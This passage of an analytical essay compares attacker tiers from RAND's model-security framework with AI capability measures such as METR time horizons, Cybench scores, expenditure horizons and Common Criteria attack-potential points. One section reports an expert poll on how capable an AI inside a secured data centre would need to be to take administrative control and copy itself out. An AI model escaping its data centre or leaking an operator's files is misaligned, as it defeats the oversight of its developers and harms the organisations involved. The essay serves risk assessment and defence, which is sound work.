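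If the failure rate is constant, a model with a 50% horizon of exactly 80 hours has a 50% chance of completing the 80-hour task in the invented example and a 71% chance of completing each 40-hour task. Its chance of completing the 480-hour chain is 0.5^6, or 1.6%, and its chance of completing all 124 tasks is practically zero. For an even chance at the whole operation, it would need a 5,000-hour horizon, the same figure obtained by multiplying people by hours. Dividing the work therefore does not lower the required horizon if failure rates are constant, every piece is essential and nobody can correct a failure.

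The second view therefore depends on noticing failures and trying again. If each new attempt has the same chance as the first, the results are:

| Attempts allowed at each task | Chance of completing the chain (11 tasks) | Chance of completing everything (124 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | Practically zero |
| 2 | 31% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 68% | 4% |
| 5 | 95% | 74% |

Allowing up to five attempts would raise the labour from 5,000 hours to at most about 7,100 on average, because most tasks succeed on the first or second attempt.

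Retrying works only if somebody can tell which piece has failed. Greenblatt found models especially strong on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, because an agent can write tests and keep fixing whatever fails them. He put the 50% horizon on such tasks at around 20 times the figure for METR's suite. In Ought's relay, players could check a final answer automatically, but a one-line bug was still there at the end of a 41-person chain. Knowing the answer was wrong didn't tell them which line to fix. An attacker also can't freely repeat a step if the failed attempt has alerted the target.

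The table also assumes that repeated attempts at a task are independent, which is often untrue. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. Retries help only with the mixed third. If all eleven tasks in the chain followed this pattern, unlimited retries would raise the chance of success on each task from about 50% to 67%, and on the whole chain from 0.05% to 1.2%. The attackers would need a person or a different model for the tasks that this one always fails.

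The same consistency makes p^k too pessimistic for repetitive work, because a model that completes a task once will probably complete a near-identical one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which four runs of the same task all had to succeed. This requirement shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4. If runs were independent and all tasks shared one constant failure rate, the factor would be 4.

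METR's curve also conflicts with simple multiplication. With the slope used earlier (β = 0.6), a model with an 80-hour horizon has a 17% chance of completing a single 480-hour task, which is far longer than any METR has tested. Multiplying the curve's probabilities for the eleven shorter tasks gives only 0.6%. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds. If so, splitting a long task into parts that each start fresh could make success less likely. But Zhao shows that the same curve could arise if the failure rate stayed constant within each task and some tasks were harder than others. Horizon curves alone can't show which explanation is right, so an attacker can't use them to determine whether splitting a task would improve the odds.

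## Third view: use a team or a budget as the unit

On the third view, the analyst compares the AI with what a whole team gets done in a given time, or with what a given sum of money buys. Unlike the two earlier methods, this doesn't require knowing how long each person works or how the team divides the work.

A family moving house compares removal firms this way. If one firm quotes £900 for a day's work and another quotes £700 for two days, the family can choose without knowing how many people each firm will send or how they will divide the work. The quotes already allow for breaks, waiting, and workers getting in each other's way.

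The same approach looks promising for attackers, because much of the data already comes in these units. RAND gives a duration and a budget for every tier, hacking competitions record how long whole teams take, and AI developers know what it costs to run a model.

### The hacking horizon

The best-known attempt to use a team as the unit is the security forecast that Romeo Dean wrote for AI 2027, a scenario of AI progress published in April 2025. Dean measures a hacking task by how long it would take a top professional team of five people. An AI's hacking horizon is the task length at which it can solve half of the tasks, so an AI with a five-hour horizon can solve half of the tasks that would take the team five hours.

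The AI's computing must also cost no more than the wages of the people it replaces, with any extra costs on either side, such as renting processors, included. At $150 an hour, the AI's budget for a task that takes five people five hours would be $3,750. In the benchmark scores behind the forecast, the AI also gets ten chances to submit an answer and learns each time whether it was right. An attacker on a real system often would not get that feedback.

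Those scores come from *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of 40 tasks from four professional-level "capture the flag" competitions. In these competitions, teams find and exploit weaknesses in prepared files and systems to retrieve a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* rates each task by its first solve time, the time the first human team took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, the models tested in 2024 solved no task with a first solve time above 11 minutes.

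A first solve time is the fastest team's elapsed time, whereas METR uses a geometric mean. If three teams solve a task in one, two and four hours, the first solve time is one hour, while METR's measure would be two. A first solve time also doesn't show how many people worked on the task. Teams score points by solving as many tasks as they can, so a two-hour first solve could be two hours of work by one person while the others worked on something else, or ten person-hours by a team of five. The hacking horizon's figure of five people therefore comes from Dean, not from the data.

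Dean converts first solve times into a hacking horizon in two steps. First, because competition tasks have clearer goals than most hacking, Dean treats success on nearly all Cybench tasks of a given length as equivalent to success on half of all hacking tasks of that length. Second, Dean divides the length by five, because organisers choose problems that somebody can solve, whereas Dean assumes that a team attacking a real target would typically have to try about five equally long approaches before one worked. A perfect score on Cybench, including the 25-hour task, therefore becomes a hacking horizon of five hours.

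Allowing for failed approaches makes sense, but it isn't clear that this should shorten the horizon. The hacking horizon is defined to include all the time a team takes, so if a team tries five approaches of five hours each and only one works, the task counts as 25 hours, not five. The horizon could arguably be even longer, because an AI that can carry out a 25-hour approach and recognise when one has failed might complete a real task on which a team would spend 125 hours. The same perfect score could therefore mean a horizon of 5, 25 or 125 hours.

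Dean's version gives the lowest of these figures. The division may also adjust for other ways in which real attacks are harder. Zhang and colleagues note that a competition task typically tests one skill, while real hacking can involve chaining several vulnerabilities.

Cybench also can't measure horizons longer than five hours, because a model can't score above 100%. For all longer horizons, Dean extrapolates from a forecast of how much AI will speed up AI research, assuming that research ability and hacking ability rise together.

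### From team hours back to headcount

Dean then converts the hacking horizon into the number of top hackers an AI could replace:

equivalent team size = 5 × hacking horizon / hours each person works

The forecast for August 2027 gives the leading American company's AI a hacking horizon of 400 hours. Five people working for 400 hours supply 2,000 person-hours, the same as 250 people working for 8 hours or 10 people working for 200. The calculation for each date is as follows:

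| Forecast date | Hacking horizon | Person-hours for five people | Team replaced for 8 hours: published (recomputed) | Team replaced for 200 hours: published (recomputed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 25 | 3 (3.1) | Below 1 (0.1) |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 120 | 15 (15) | Below 1 (0.6) |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 2,000 | 250 (250) | 10 (10) |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 1 million | 100,000 (125,000) | 6,000 (5,000) |

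This step gives up the main advantage of using a team as the unit, which is that nobody needs to know how five people share their work. Converting the hacking horizon into 250 people for a day assumes that hours are interchangeable, just as the first view does. Dean recognises that a larger team has to include less able people and has less time to work through steps in order, but can also work in parallel and specialise. AI 2027 doesn't estimate these effects and only assumes that they "roughly cancel out".

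They are unlikely to cancel at every team size. For example, a task that takes ten people 200 hours may contain a piece that takes one person a month, and 250 people could not finish that piece in a day.

The forecast also describes 200 hours inconsistently. It describes the two time budgets as a work day and "a work week", but then interprets the result for ten hackers as a month's work. Dean must have meant a month, because a calendar week has only 168 hours and 200 hours is five 40-hour work weeks.

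A change in the success rate makes a larger difference. The hacking horizon requires success on 50% of tasks, but AI 2027 defines the number of hackers replaced by success on 95% of them, and the conversion doesn't adjust for the difference. On the logistic curve used earlier for METR's measure (with β = 0.6), a 95% horizon is about a thirtieth of a 50% horizon. The 2,000 person-hours would shrink to about 67, so the AI would replace about eight hackers for a day instead of 250. That slope is illustrative, and hacking tasks may have a different one, but any realistic slope would reduce the headcount considerably.

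In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its own forecasts with events. It estimated that quantitative measures of progress, including benchmark scores and company revenue, had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. It judged that AI was already very good at helping human hackers, but found it unclear how well AI could hack alone. The dates in the table are therefore a poor guide to current ability, especially since researchers have now measured cyber horizons directly in single workers' hours. The definitions and the arithmetic don't depend on the dates.

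### A team of five matches none of RAND's tiers

RAND's tiers have 1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people, so comparing them with a hacking horizon requires converting each to a team of five. Dividing the earlier person-hour totals by five gives horizons of 5 to 11 hours for OC1, 24 to 64 hours for OC2, 1,000 to 3,000 hours for an OC3 syndicate, 40,000 hours for OC4, and 800,000 to 2 million hours for OC5. Five people would each have to work for 20 years to reach the OC4 figure. This conversion has every weakness of multiplying people by hours, and the division by five is also arbitrary.

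An evaluator could avoid this by giving each tier its own unit. An OC4 horizon, for example, would be the time T for which an AI completes half of the tasks that take a 100-person agency team time T. This would remove the need to convert between team sizes, but it would require timing teams. At $150 an hour, one year-long attempt by 100 people would cost $30 million in labour, and METR typically gets about four attempts per task. Four attempts by a team of five at a one-day task would cost $24,000. Competitions provide team times at no cost to the evaluator, but the longest time in Cybench is just over a day.

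### The poll on breaking out of a data centre

Since no one has timed teams on very long tasks, Dean asked security professionals for estimates at an online session in January 2025. They considered an AI that does automated research inside an SL4 data centre, and estimated how long a hacking task, in days, it would need to be able to complete to break the centre's security from inside. The task lengths followed the definition of the hacking horizon, so they refer to a top team of five.

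The combined answers were 271 days for finding flaws in its own server and taking full administrative control, and 303 days for copying itself out of the data centre despite human precautions. AI 2027 lists ten participants and a response rate of 90%. For an earlier workshop with the same response rate, it lists 27 answers from 30 participants, so the 2025 figures probably come from nine people.

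Dean describes both results as roughly a one-year horizon, or 3,000 hours, without showing the conversion. The figure may come from rounding up to a full year of eight-hour days, since 365 × 8 is 2,920. The result changes considerably with the number of hours in a day:

| Hours counted as a day | Taking control (271 days) | Copying itself out (303 days) | Person-hours for five people |
|---|---|---|---|
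| 8, on weekdays only | 1,550 hours | 1,730 hours | 7,700 to 8,700 |
| 8, every day | 2,170 hours | 2,430 hours | 10,800 to 12,100 |
| Dean's conversion | 3,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 15,000 |
| 24, every day | 6,510 hours | 7,280 hours | 32,500 to 36,400 |

The forecast treats a work day as eight hours elsewhere, which supports the eight-hour reading. But Cybench's times are elapsed times, so its hardest task takes about one 24-hour day or three eight-hour days, and someone thinking of competitions could well have meant 24-hour days. Five people can't work around the clock for nine months, however, so the person-hours in the last row are an upper limit.

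At 15,000 person-hours, the task takes as much labour as the longest OC3 syndicate operation and 7.5% of OC4's 200,000 person-hours. Even the highest figure in the table is less than a fifth of OC4's total. This seems to conflict with RAND's definition of SL4, under which a data centre can likely withstand most attacks by 100 people working for a year. It seems odd that an AI able to match five people working for a year and a half could break the security of an SL4 data centre.

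The starting positions explain at least part of the difference. The AI in the poll already runs on the data centre's servers, while RAND's outside attacker has to spend part of the year reaching them. RAND's tiers account for the value of inside access, since OC3 puts a disgruntled employee with few resources in the same tier as a ten-person syndicate.

The two figures also measure different things. OC4's 200,000 hours are the labour available for a whole operation, while 3,000 hours is the length of a single task that the AI can complete with a 50% success rate. An AI with that horizon could attempt many such tasks, or run many copies of itself, and so do far more than 15,000 person-hours of work. The poll therefore can't show that 15,000 hours of labour is enough to defeat SL4.

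Dean didn't treat the horizon as decisive either. The scenario gives the leading Chinese company's AI a horizon of 4,000 hours by December 2027. According to AI 2027, that horizon would imply a 50% chance of copying itself out, but Dean lowered the estimate to 10% because the data centre would have SL5 protection by then.

### METR's expenditure horizon

Measuring effort in money also avoids splitting a team's work into individual hours. METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and human workers achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than the workers below that budget and less above it.

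Suppose people can make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 spent on their labour. An agent finds a 1% speedup with its first $500 and then makes no further progress. With $500, people would achieve only 0.2%, so the agent is well ahead. With $2,500, they would match the agent's 1%, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500, even though the last $2,000 produced no further speedup.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

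To estimate the cost of the human work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind a much larger set of records from the code and discussion. The result was 10 hours for each 1%, but the model's estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors' own, so METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58. That gives about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

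Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026 and worked alone, each with up to $10,000 for running the model and its experiments. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of $0 because their apparent gains turned out to be noise. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. The two highest were GPT-5.5's, at $2,300 for a speedup of about 1%, and Opus 4.8's, at $3,300 for about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's, and rejected others as brittle. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...* notes that METR hasn't applied the measure to newer models such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

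Measuring in money lets METR include costs that a time horizon leaves out. METR's time horizon doesn't fully specify how much an agent may spend on computing or experiments, and this matters more as agents' costs approach those of people. In the speedrun, experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. This also makes it awkward to convert the dollar figure back into hours. At $150 an hour, $3,300 is 22 hours, but most of the agent's spending went on processors rather than anything resembling labour.

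The result also depends heavily on the price of human work, which METR considers very uncertain. If people could achieve each 1% for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120. If each 1% cost $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. A tenfold range in the human price therefore changes the horizon 120-fold, although the agent's work is the same. METR considers comparisons between models more reliable than the dollar amounts, because a change in the human price affects all the models similarly.

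An expenditure horizon doesn't scale up to a larger budget. According to METR, agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so they quickly use up the easy ones and fall behind people, who can find other kinds. A second run costs as much as the first but mostly finds the same things. Giving OC4's $10 million to an agent with a $3,300 horizon would therefore not produce the equivalent of 3,000 successful small projects. At some point, agents may stop falling behind as budgets grow. The curves for agents and people would then never cross, and the expenditure horizon would be undefined.

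The measure is also hard to apply to attacks. METR recommends it for problems with a clear numerical goal and fairly steady progress, but an attacker who is 90% of the way into a network may have gained nothing, and there is no obvious equivalent of a 1% speedup. An evaluator could instead estimate how the chance of a successful break-in rises with spending, but would need many attempts at each budget, by both people and AI.

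A less drastic option is to keep METR's hour scale and add a spending limit. An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, does this with an "affordable" time horizon, the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a set fraction of the human cost. The limits range from 1/4 to 1/32 of that cost. If a model completes 70% of tasks of a certain length, and 80% of those successes are within the limit, its affordable success rate is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, so that length is still within the horizon. This works for pass-or-fail tasks such as break-ins, but it still requires an estimate of the human cost, and for a large team that again means adding up people's hours.

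### How much labour each tier's budget buys

RAND's tiers have budgets, so one could skip the hours and ask what an AI could do with $10 million, but only if the budget represents the whole cost of the human team. The table compares each tier's budget ceiling with its labour cost, using the earlier person-hour totals and METR's wage of $150 an hour.

| Tier | Budget ceiling | Implied cost per person-hour | Hours the budget buys at $150 | Share of the tier's labour |
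|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | $18 to $42 | 7 | 12 to 28% |
| OC2 | $10,000 | $31 to $83 | 67 | 21 to 56% |
| OC3 (syndicate only) | $1 million | $67 to $200 | 6,700 | 44 to 133% |
| OC4 | $10 million | $50 | 67,000 | 33% |
| OC5 | $1 billion | $100 to $250 | 6.7 million | 67 to 167% |

At $150 an hour, OC4's stated 200,000 hours of labour would cost $30 million, three times its $10 million budget. Many attackers earn less than the American AI researchers whose pay METR had in mind, and $50 an hour, or $100,000 a year, is a plausible salary. But salaries at that rate would use up the whole budget, leaving nothing for travel, equipment, bribes or other expenses.

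It therefore matters whether the budget includes salaries. The definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce list infrastructure separately from the budget but don't mention pay. The lower tiers suggest that RAND meant spending other than wages. An amateur who attacks a company alone for several days doesn't pay themselves, so the $1,000 makes more sense as money for tools and services. A state agency also pays its staff whether or not they work on a particular operation, but RAND's warning about a state's low marginal costs concerns earlier investment in tools, and RAND doesn't extend it to wages.

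Whether the budget includes salaries changes the comparison with AI by a factor of up to four. If salaries are included, an OC4 operation costs at most $10 million. If they are excluded, the same operation could cost $40 million, with $30 million for labour at METR's wage and $10 million for everything else. In that case, an evaluator who gave an AI $10 million would be giving it a quarter of what the human operation costs. Even with $40 million, the AI would lack the "vast infrastructure" and state powers that RAND gives an OC4 team on top of its budget.

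## Fourth view: keep effort, skill and access separate

The first three views each produce a single figure for a tier, in person-hours, task hours or dollars. On the fourth view, a tier has no such figure because labour is only one part of it. Two teams can work the same number of hours and still differ in what they know, own and can reach. An analyst comparing a team with an AI model therefore has to compare effort, skill and access separately.

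RAND's wording supports this view. Besides people and time, its top two tiers include infrastructure, state powers such as legal cover and interception, and skills beyond hacking. OC5 adds long-established access and expertise ahead of the public state of the art. An analyst could convert one of these resources into hours and add it to the total if extra hours could make up for lacking it. They can partly do so for a few of these resources and hardly at all for others.

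### What more hours can replace

Some infrastructure has a market price. According to RAND, a software flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. At $150 an hour, that is 67 to 16,700 hours of labour, and OC4's entire $10 million budget would buy only four flaws at the top price. Monitoring software and a few extra layers of defence can stop an attacker with two such flaws but may not stop one with 50. A state can build up a large stock without finding or buying the flaws itself. Chinese law, for example, requires people who discover a flaw to report it to the state before they tell the vendor. That supply depends on a government's authority, so it can't be converted into hours of the attackers' work.

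Access built up over decades is harder still to replace. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption machines, and used their control to weaken the encryption. A rival could hire engineers to design a weakened machine within a year. Persuading foreign governments to trust and buy it would take much longer, and extra staff would barely speed that up.

Legal cover mostly changes an attacker's risks rather than the amount of work. Criminals break into companies without it, and they can spend extra hours hiding their identity and location, which reduces the chance of arrest but doesn't let them act openly. The value of legal cover also depends on where the target is. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state stealing in secret, but it warns that a company is much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services use state power at home.

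More hours could replace the power to intercept communications, but the number needed is unpredictable. A state may be able to order a telecommunications company to hand over traffic. Anyone else would have to break into that company first, and this extra operation might be as hard as the original one and might fail.

Physical operations need somebody in the right place. The CIA, for example, studied the signals that an Egyptian cipher machine gave off, then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. More hours of analysis at headquarters would not have put microphones in that office. Better codebreaking might have made them unnecessary, but only if the cipher had a weakness.

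Human intelligence work varies more, because some of it takes little effort. For instance, an employee may reveal a research finding in casual conversation at a conference dinner, even if no spy has spent years recruiting them. An AI model can write a persuasive message to that employee, but a person has to attend the dinner.

Expertise is the part that extra hours can most plausibly replace, since outsiders can often rediscover what an agency knows. IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, by 1974, and the US National Security Agency already knew about it. Public researchers found it only in the late 1980s, more than a decade later, and nobody in 1974 could have estimated how many hours that would take. An AI model that is good at original research might close such a gap much faster, and the quality of its research would then matter more than whether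 it could supply 200,000 hours of labour.

### An insider and a syndicate in the same tier

Attacks in the same tier can take very different amounts of labour. OC3 can include both a ten-person criminal syndicate that works for several months and a disgruntled employee who spends four hours copying files they already have permission to open. The syndicate puts in 5,000 to 15,000 person-hours, at least 1,250 times as much work as the employee.

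The two attackers share a tier because defending against each costs about the same, and RAND's SL3 benchmark includes the measures needed against both. The shared tier is a poor guide to how long either has to work. If an analyst used one figure for OC3, 5,000 hours would be far too high for the employee, and four hours would be far too low for the outsider.

The choice matters for AI because companies give models access to their systems. A model working as an agent inside a company, with permission to open sensitive files, starts with an insider's access and might be able to leak those files even with a very short time horizon. If an outsider ran the same model, it would first have to break in, so its horizon would matter much more.

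The tiers above are cumulative, so an OC4 team must be able to match what an insider can do, perhaps by recruiting one. OC4's 200,000 hours of labour don't show whether a particular team has managed this.

### Rating the feasibility of each attack method

RAND's experts judged feasibility directly rather than deriving it from a tier's labour. Each of their 1-to-5 scores combines the chances that the target has the weakness, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to, given the costs and risks. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker steal the model's weights, even if more steps are needed.

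The score for bribery, for example, depends on whether the company has an employee who would accept a bribe, whether the attacker can find and pay that person, and whether the attacker would risk exposure. More hours help the attacker find such an employee, but they don't make employees more willing to accept a bribe.

Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues for their 2026 study of research insights rated human intelligence threats, which include bribery, as highly feasible at every tier. Labour rises more than 400,000-fold from the bottom of OC1 to the top of OC5, so it is a very poor guide to the feasibility of these threats. However, the experts gave yes-or-no judgements, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that most experts thought an attack was feasible, rather than that they thought it was very likely to work.

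Other methods do depend on the tier. In RAND's 2024 assessment, eight of the 38 were likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. An OC4 team has more people, more infrastructure and a state's powers, and we can't tell from the scores which of these made the difference. The scores therefore don't establish that the eight methods require more than the 15,000 hours available to the largest OC3 syndicate.

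The OC3 scores are especially hard to relate to hours because the score for each method describes whichever attacker in the tier is best at it. The score for one method may be based on the insider and the score for the next on the syndicate, so there may be no real attacker with all the abilities the scores imply.

### Describing an attacker by six attributes

An alternative is to rate attackers on several attributes instead of assigning each to a single tier. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) drew partly on RAND's tiers to propose six attributes, each with its own scale. The taxonomy is for developers who need to specify which attackers they have in mind before testing a model. An attacker's profile is the full set of six ratings, and no single rating should determine how dangerous the attacker is.

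RAND's two kinds of OC3 attacker look quite different on these scales. The placements below are approximate, because RAND's definition leaves some attributes open:

| Attribute | Ten-person syndicate | Lone insider |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (ability to use and modify AI models) | Not specified | Not specified |
| Prior domain knowledge (here, of hacking) | High | Lower |
| Organisational capacity | Group, roughly 4 to 12 people | One person or a small cluster |
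| Operational infrastructure | Dedicated: the attackers control their own | Privileged: access through a position |
| Financial capacity | Up to $1 million | Probably under $50,000 |
| Time horizon | A month or more | Not specified |

Zhang counts an insider's access as infrastructure, which is what attackers control now. Zhang keeps this separate from financial capacity, which is what they could still acquire. This separation avoids a problem with RAND's budgets, which leave out tools a state has already paid for.

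The name of the last attribute, "time horizon", is confusing because METR uses the same term to describe a model. In Zhang's taxonomy, it means how long an attacker pursues a goal, including preparation, and its five levels run from under 24 hours to six months or more. Someone who spends seven months planning an attack, mostly waiting, would be at the top of Zhang's scale even if they used a model with a two-hour METR horizon throughout.

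Separate scales preserve information, but they make attackers difficult to rank. Five of the attributes have five levels and infrastructure has four, which allows 12,500 different profiles. If one attacker has more money and another has better access, choosing the more dangerous one requires deciding how much each attribute matters. The time scale also can't distinguish OC4 from OC5, because a one-year operation and a five-year one both get the top rating.

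### Adding points for each factor

Product testers have long had a way to weigh such factors. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of products, gives points for five things that an attack requires:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to a fortnight; 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for limits of two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
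| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack can't be carried out |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

The evaluator adds the points to get the "attack potential" needed. A total of 0 to 9 is basic, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and 25 or more beyond high. In one example from the standard, guessing a short numerical password takes about 42 hours on average. The attack scores 1 point for taking more than a day but less than a week, and none for the other factors, because a layman could do it with ordinary equipment and no special knowledge.

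This method can give the two OC3 attackers similar ratings without treating their hours as similar. Suppose an insider needs less than a day (0 points), proficient skill (3), critical knowledge (11), easy access (1) and standard equipment (0), for a total of 15. A syndicate needs three months (10), expert skill (6), only public knowledge (0), easy access (1) and standard equipment (0), for a total of 17. Both attacks rate as moderate, although the insider works for at most a day and the syndicate's ten members work 5,000 hours.

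Extra people add little to the score. One expert scores 6 points. Multiple experts score 8, but only if different steps require expert skill in strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation. Ten experts in the same field still score 6, and several proficient people still score 3.

A larger team can lower the score by saving time. Suppose an attack takes one expert six months, or about 1,000 hours, and needs nothing else that earns points. It scores 17 for time and 6 for expertise, a total of 23, which is rated high. If six experts in the same field could divide the work perfectly and finish in a month, the total would fall to 10, which is rated enhanced-basic, even though the labour would still be about 1,000 hours.

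The scale is also too short for RAND's upper tiers. An operation that lasts more than six months and needs experts in several fields scores 27 from those two factors alone. That score is already rated "beyond high", so the ratings can't distinguish a year's work by 100 people from several years' work by 1,000.

### Does a points table just hide another conversion?

Adding points makes the factors interchangeable, which is also the fourth view's objection to hours. Between one month and four, each extra month adds 3 points, the same as the difference between a proficient attacker and an expert. An expert with one month therefore scores the same as a proficient attacker with two. Critical knowledge of the target adds 11 points, as much as the difference between two weeks and four months.

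The table's trade-offs are at least explicit. Anyone who thinks expertise deserves more than 6 points can change the figure and see which ratings change. Multiplying people by hours also involves a trade-off, since it treats an amateur's hour as equal to an expert's, but the result doesn't show this. Common Criteria calls its numbers "not mathematically proven", allows adjustments to suit the technology, and acknowledges that expertise or equipment can sometimes replace time.

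If a system changes its key every week and the attack takes two weeks, the window of opportunity in the table is also "none", and no amount of skill or equipment in the total makes up for it. The attacker can succeed only by working faster. AI agents working at five times human speed might finish in three days, even though the attack would take just as much labour.

A stated trade-off can still be a bad one, and the experts who use these tables disagree about the weights. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) compares the general table with a version for smartcards. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body. In the general table, time can contribute up to 19 points and expertise up to 8. The smartcard version scores finding an attack and carrying it out separately. Across both phases, time can contribute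 up to 16 points and expertise up to 13, so their weights are much closer.

Neither version was designed for remote attacks on a company. O'Donoghue notes that evaluators apply the smartcard method outside its intended uses, and that it hardly considers attacks with several parts, which is a serious gap for anyone rating a whole operation. Hours from successive steps can at least be added, but there is no obvious way to add the expertise points from two steps that the same expert carries out.

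### Comparing a profile with a model's score

METR's result is a single number, so it can't fill in a whole profile. It is evidence about how much skilled work a model can do, but not about whether the attacker can get into the building. An analyst can still use the profile to ask which parts the model supplies and which the attacker must provide.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to keep those contributions separate. It describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to run an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in a month. The paper concludes that a sophisticated attack no longer implies a sophisticated attacker. A profile that recorded only the criminal's own skill would have badly underestimated the threat.

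The points table can show what such help changes. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic under the time factor, but they can also reduce the expertise that an attacker needs. As an invented example, suppose an attack takes an expert six months, with easy access and standard equipment, and a layman with an AI model could do it in a week. The points for time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment, in that order, are:

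| Attacker | Public knowledge is enough | Critical knowledge is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert without AI, six months | 17 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 24 (high) | 17 + 6 + 11 + 1 + 0 = 35 (beyond high) |
| Layman with AI, one week | 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 (basic) | 1 + 0 + 11 + 1 + 0 = 13 (enhanced-basic) |

The model removes 22 points in both cases. That leaves almost nothing to stop the layman when public knowledge is enough, but if the attack needs closely guarded information, obtaining it becomes by far the largest obstacle. A time horizon alone wouldn't show this difference.

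Points still don't measure the chance that an attack will succeed. Jackson and colleagues found that many AI developers' thresholds for cyber risk rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios. They propose using Bayesian networks instead, which link separate factors through probabilities and can be updated as evidence arrives. An AI model's test result would be one of several inputs to such a network.

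As a simple example, suppose an operation needs both inside access, which the attacker has a 20% chance of getting, and technical work that the model has a 50% chance of completing once inside. The operation has a 10% chance of success. Doubling the model's time horizon would raise its chance of completing the technical work to about 65%, on the slope used earlier for METR's curve, and the overall chance to 13%. Even a model that never failed would raise the overall chance only to 20%. Doubling the chance of access to 40% would also raise it to 20%, with the original model.

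Finding a figure like the 20% is the hard part. RAND's feasibility scores, the obvious source, represent likelihood only roughly, on a scale from 1 to 5, so the analyst would still have to decide what probability a score of 3 stands for.

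## Whether attack work can be divided among workers

Multiplying people by hours gives OC4 a task of 200,000 hours, while counting only the longest indivisible task gives at most about 2,000. The smaller figure makes sense only if a team can divide most of its work among its members. Intelligence agencies don't publish records of how they divide an operation, but software engineers have studied how to divide work on software projects for half a century.

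### Why more people don't always save time

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that cost rises with the number of people times the number of months, but progress doesn't. People and months are interchangeable only if the workers never need to communicate, as when they reap wheat. Extra people can't speed up a job if each step has to follow the one before. Brooks thought software usually falls between these extremes, because a team can divide the work but then has to spend time on training and communication.

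Training effort grows in proportion to the number of workers, but communication can grow much faster, because n people who must all coordinate with each other form n(n−1)/2 pairs. OC3's 10 people form 45 pairs, OC4's 100 form 4,950 and OC5's 1,000 form 499,500. Managers can avoid most of these pairs by forming groups. If OC4's 100 people work in ten groups of ten, and only the group leaders talk across groups, there are 450 pairs within the groups and 45 between leaders. This works only if the job divides into ten fairly separate parts.

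Brooks's law states that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks's best-known example is a project that should take three people four months, or 12 person-months. The first month's work takes two months, which leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it. That would require four and a half people, so the manager hires two more. One of the original three spends the next month training them, while the other two complete two person-months of work. Dividing the job again among five people adds work, so more than seven person-months remain, and the five people have one month left.

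Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification, and it matters less to an agency that assigns all 100 people at the start. But for attackers too, the steps that must happen in order set the minimum number of months, and the number of independent subtasks sets the maximum number of useful people. A manager can therefore plan for fewer people over more months, but not always for more people over fewer months.

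### What COCOMO predicts for RAND's tiers

Barry Boehm's Constructive Cost Model (COCOMO) of 1981 puts numbers on this trade-off. Boehm fitted it to 63 software projects, and it gives the normal length of a project from its total labour:

months = 2.5 × (person-months)^0.38

The exponent is 0.38 for ordinary projects and 0.32 for those under tight technical constraints. The latter are shorter only when compared at the same amount of labour, because constrained projects need more labour to produce the same amount of code. In both cases, time grows much more slowly than labour. Doubling the labour lengthens an ordinary project by 30%, because projects that need more labour normally have larger teams.

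The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) updates the constants using data from 161 projects. For an average large project, it gives 3.67 × (person-months)^0.328. The table applies both versions to the tiers, interpreting RAND's vague durations as before.

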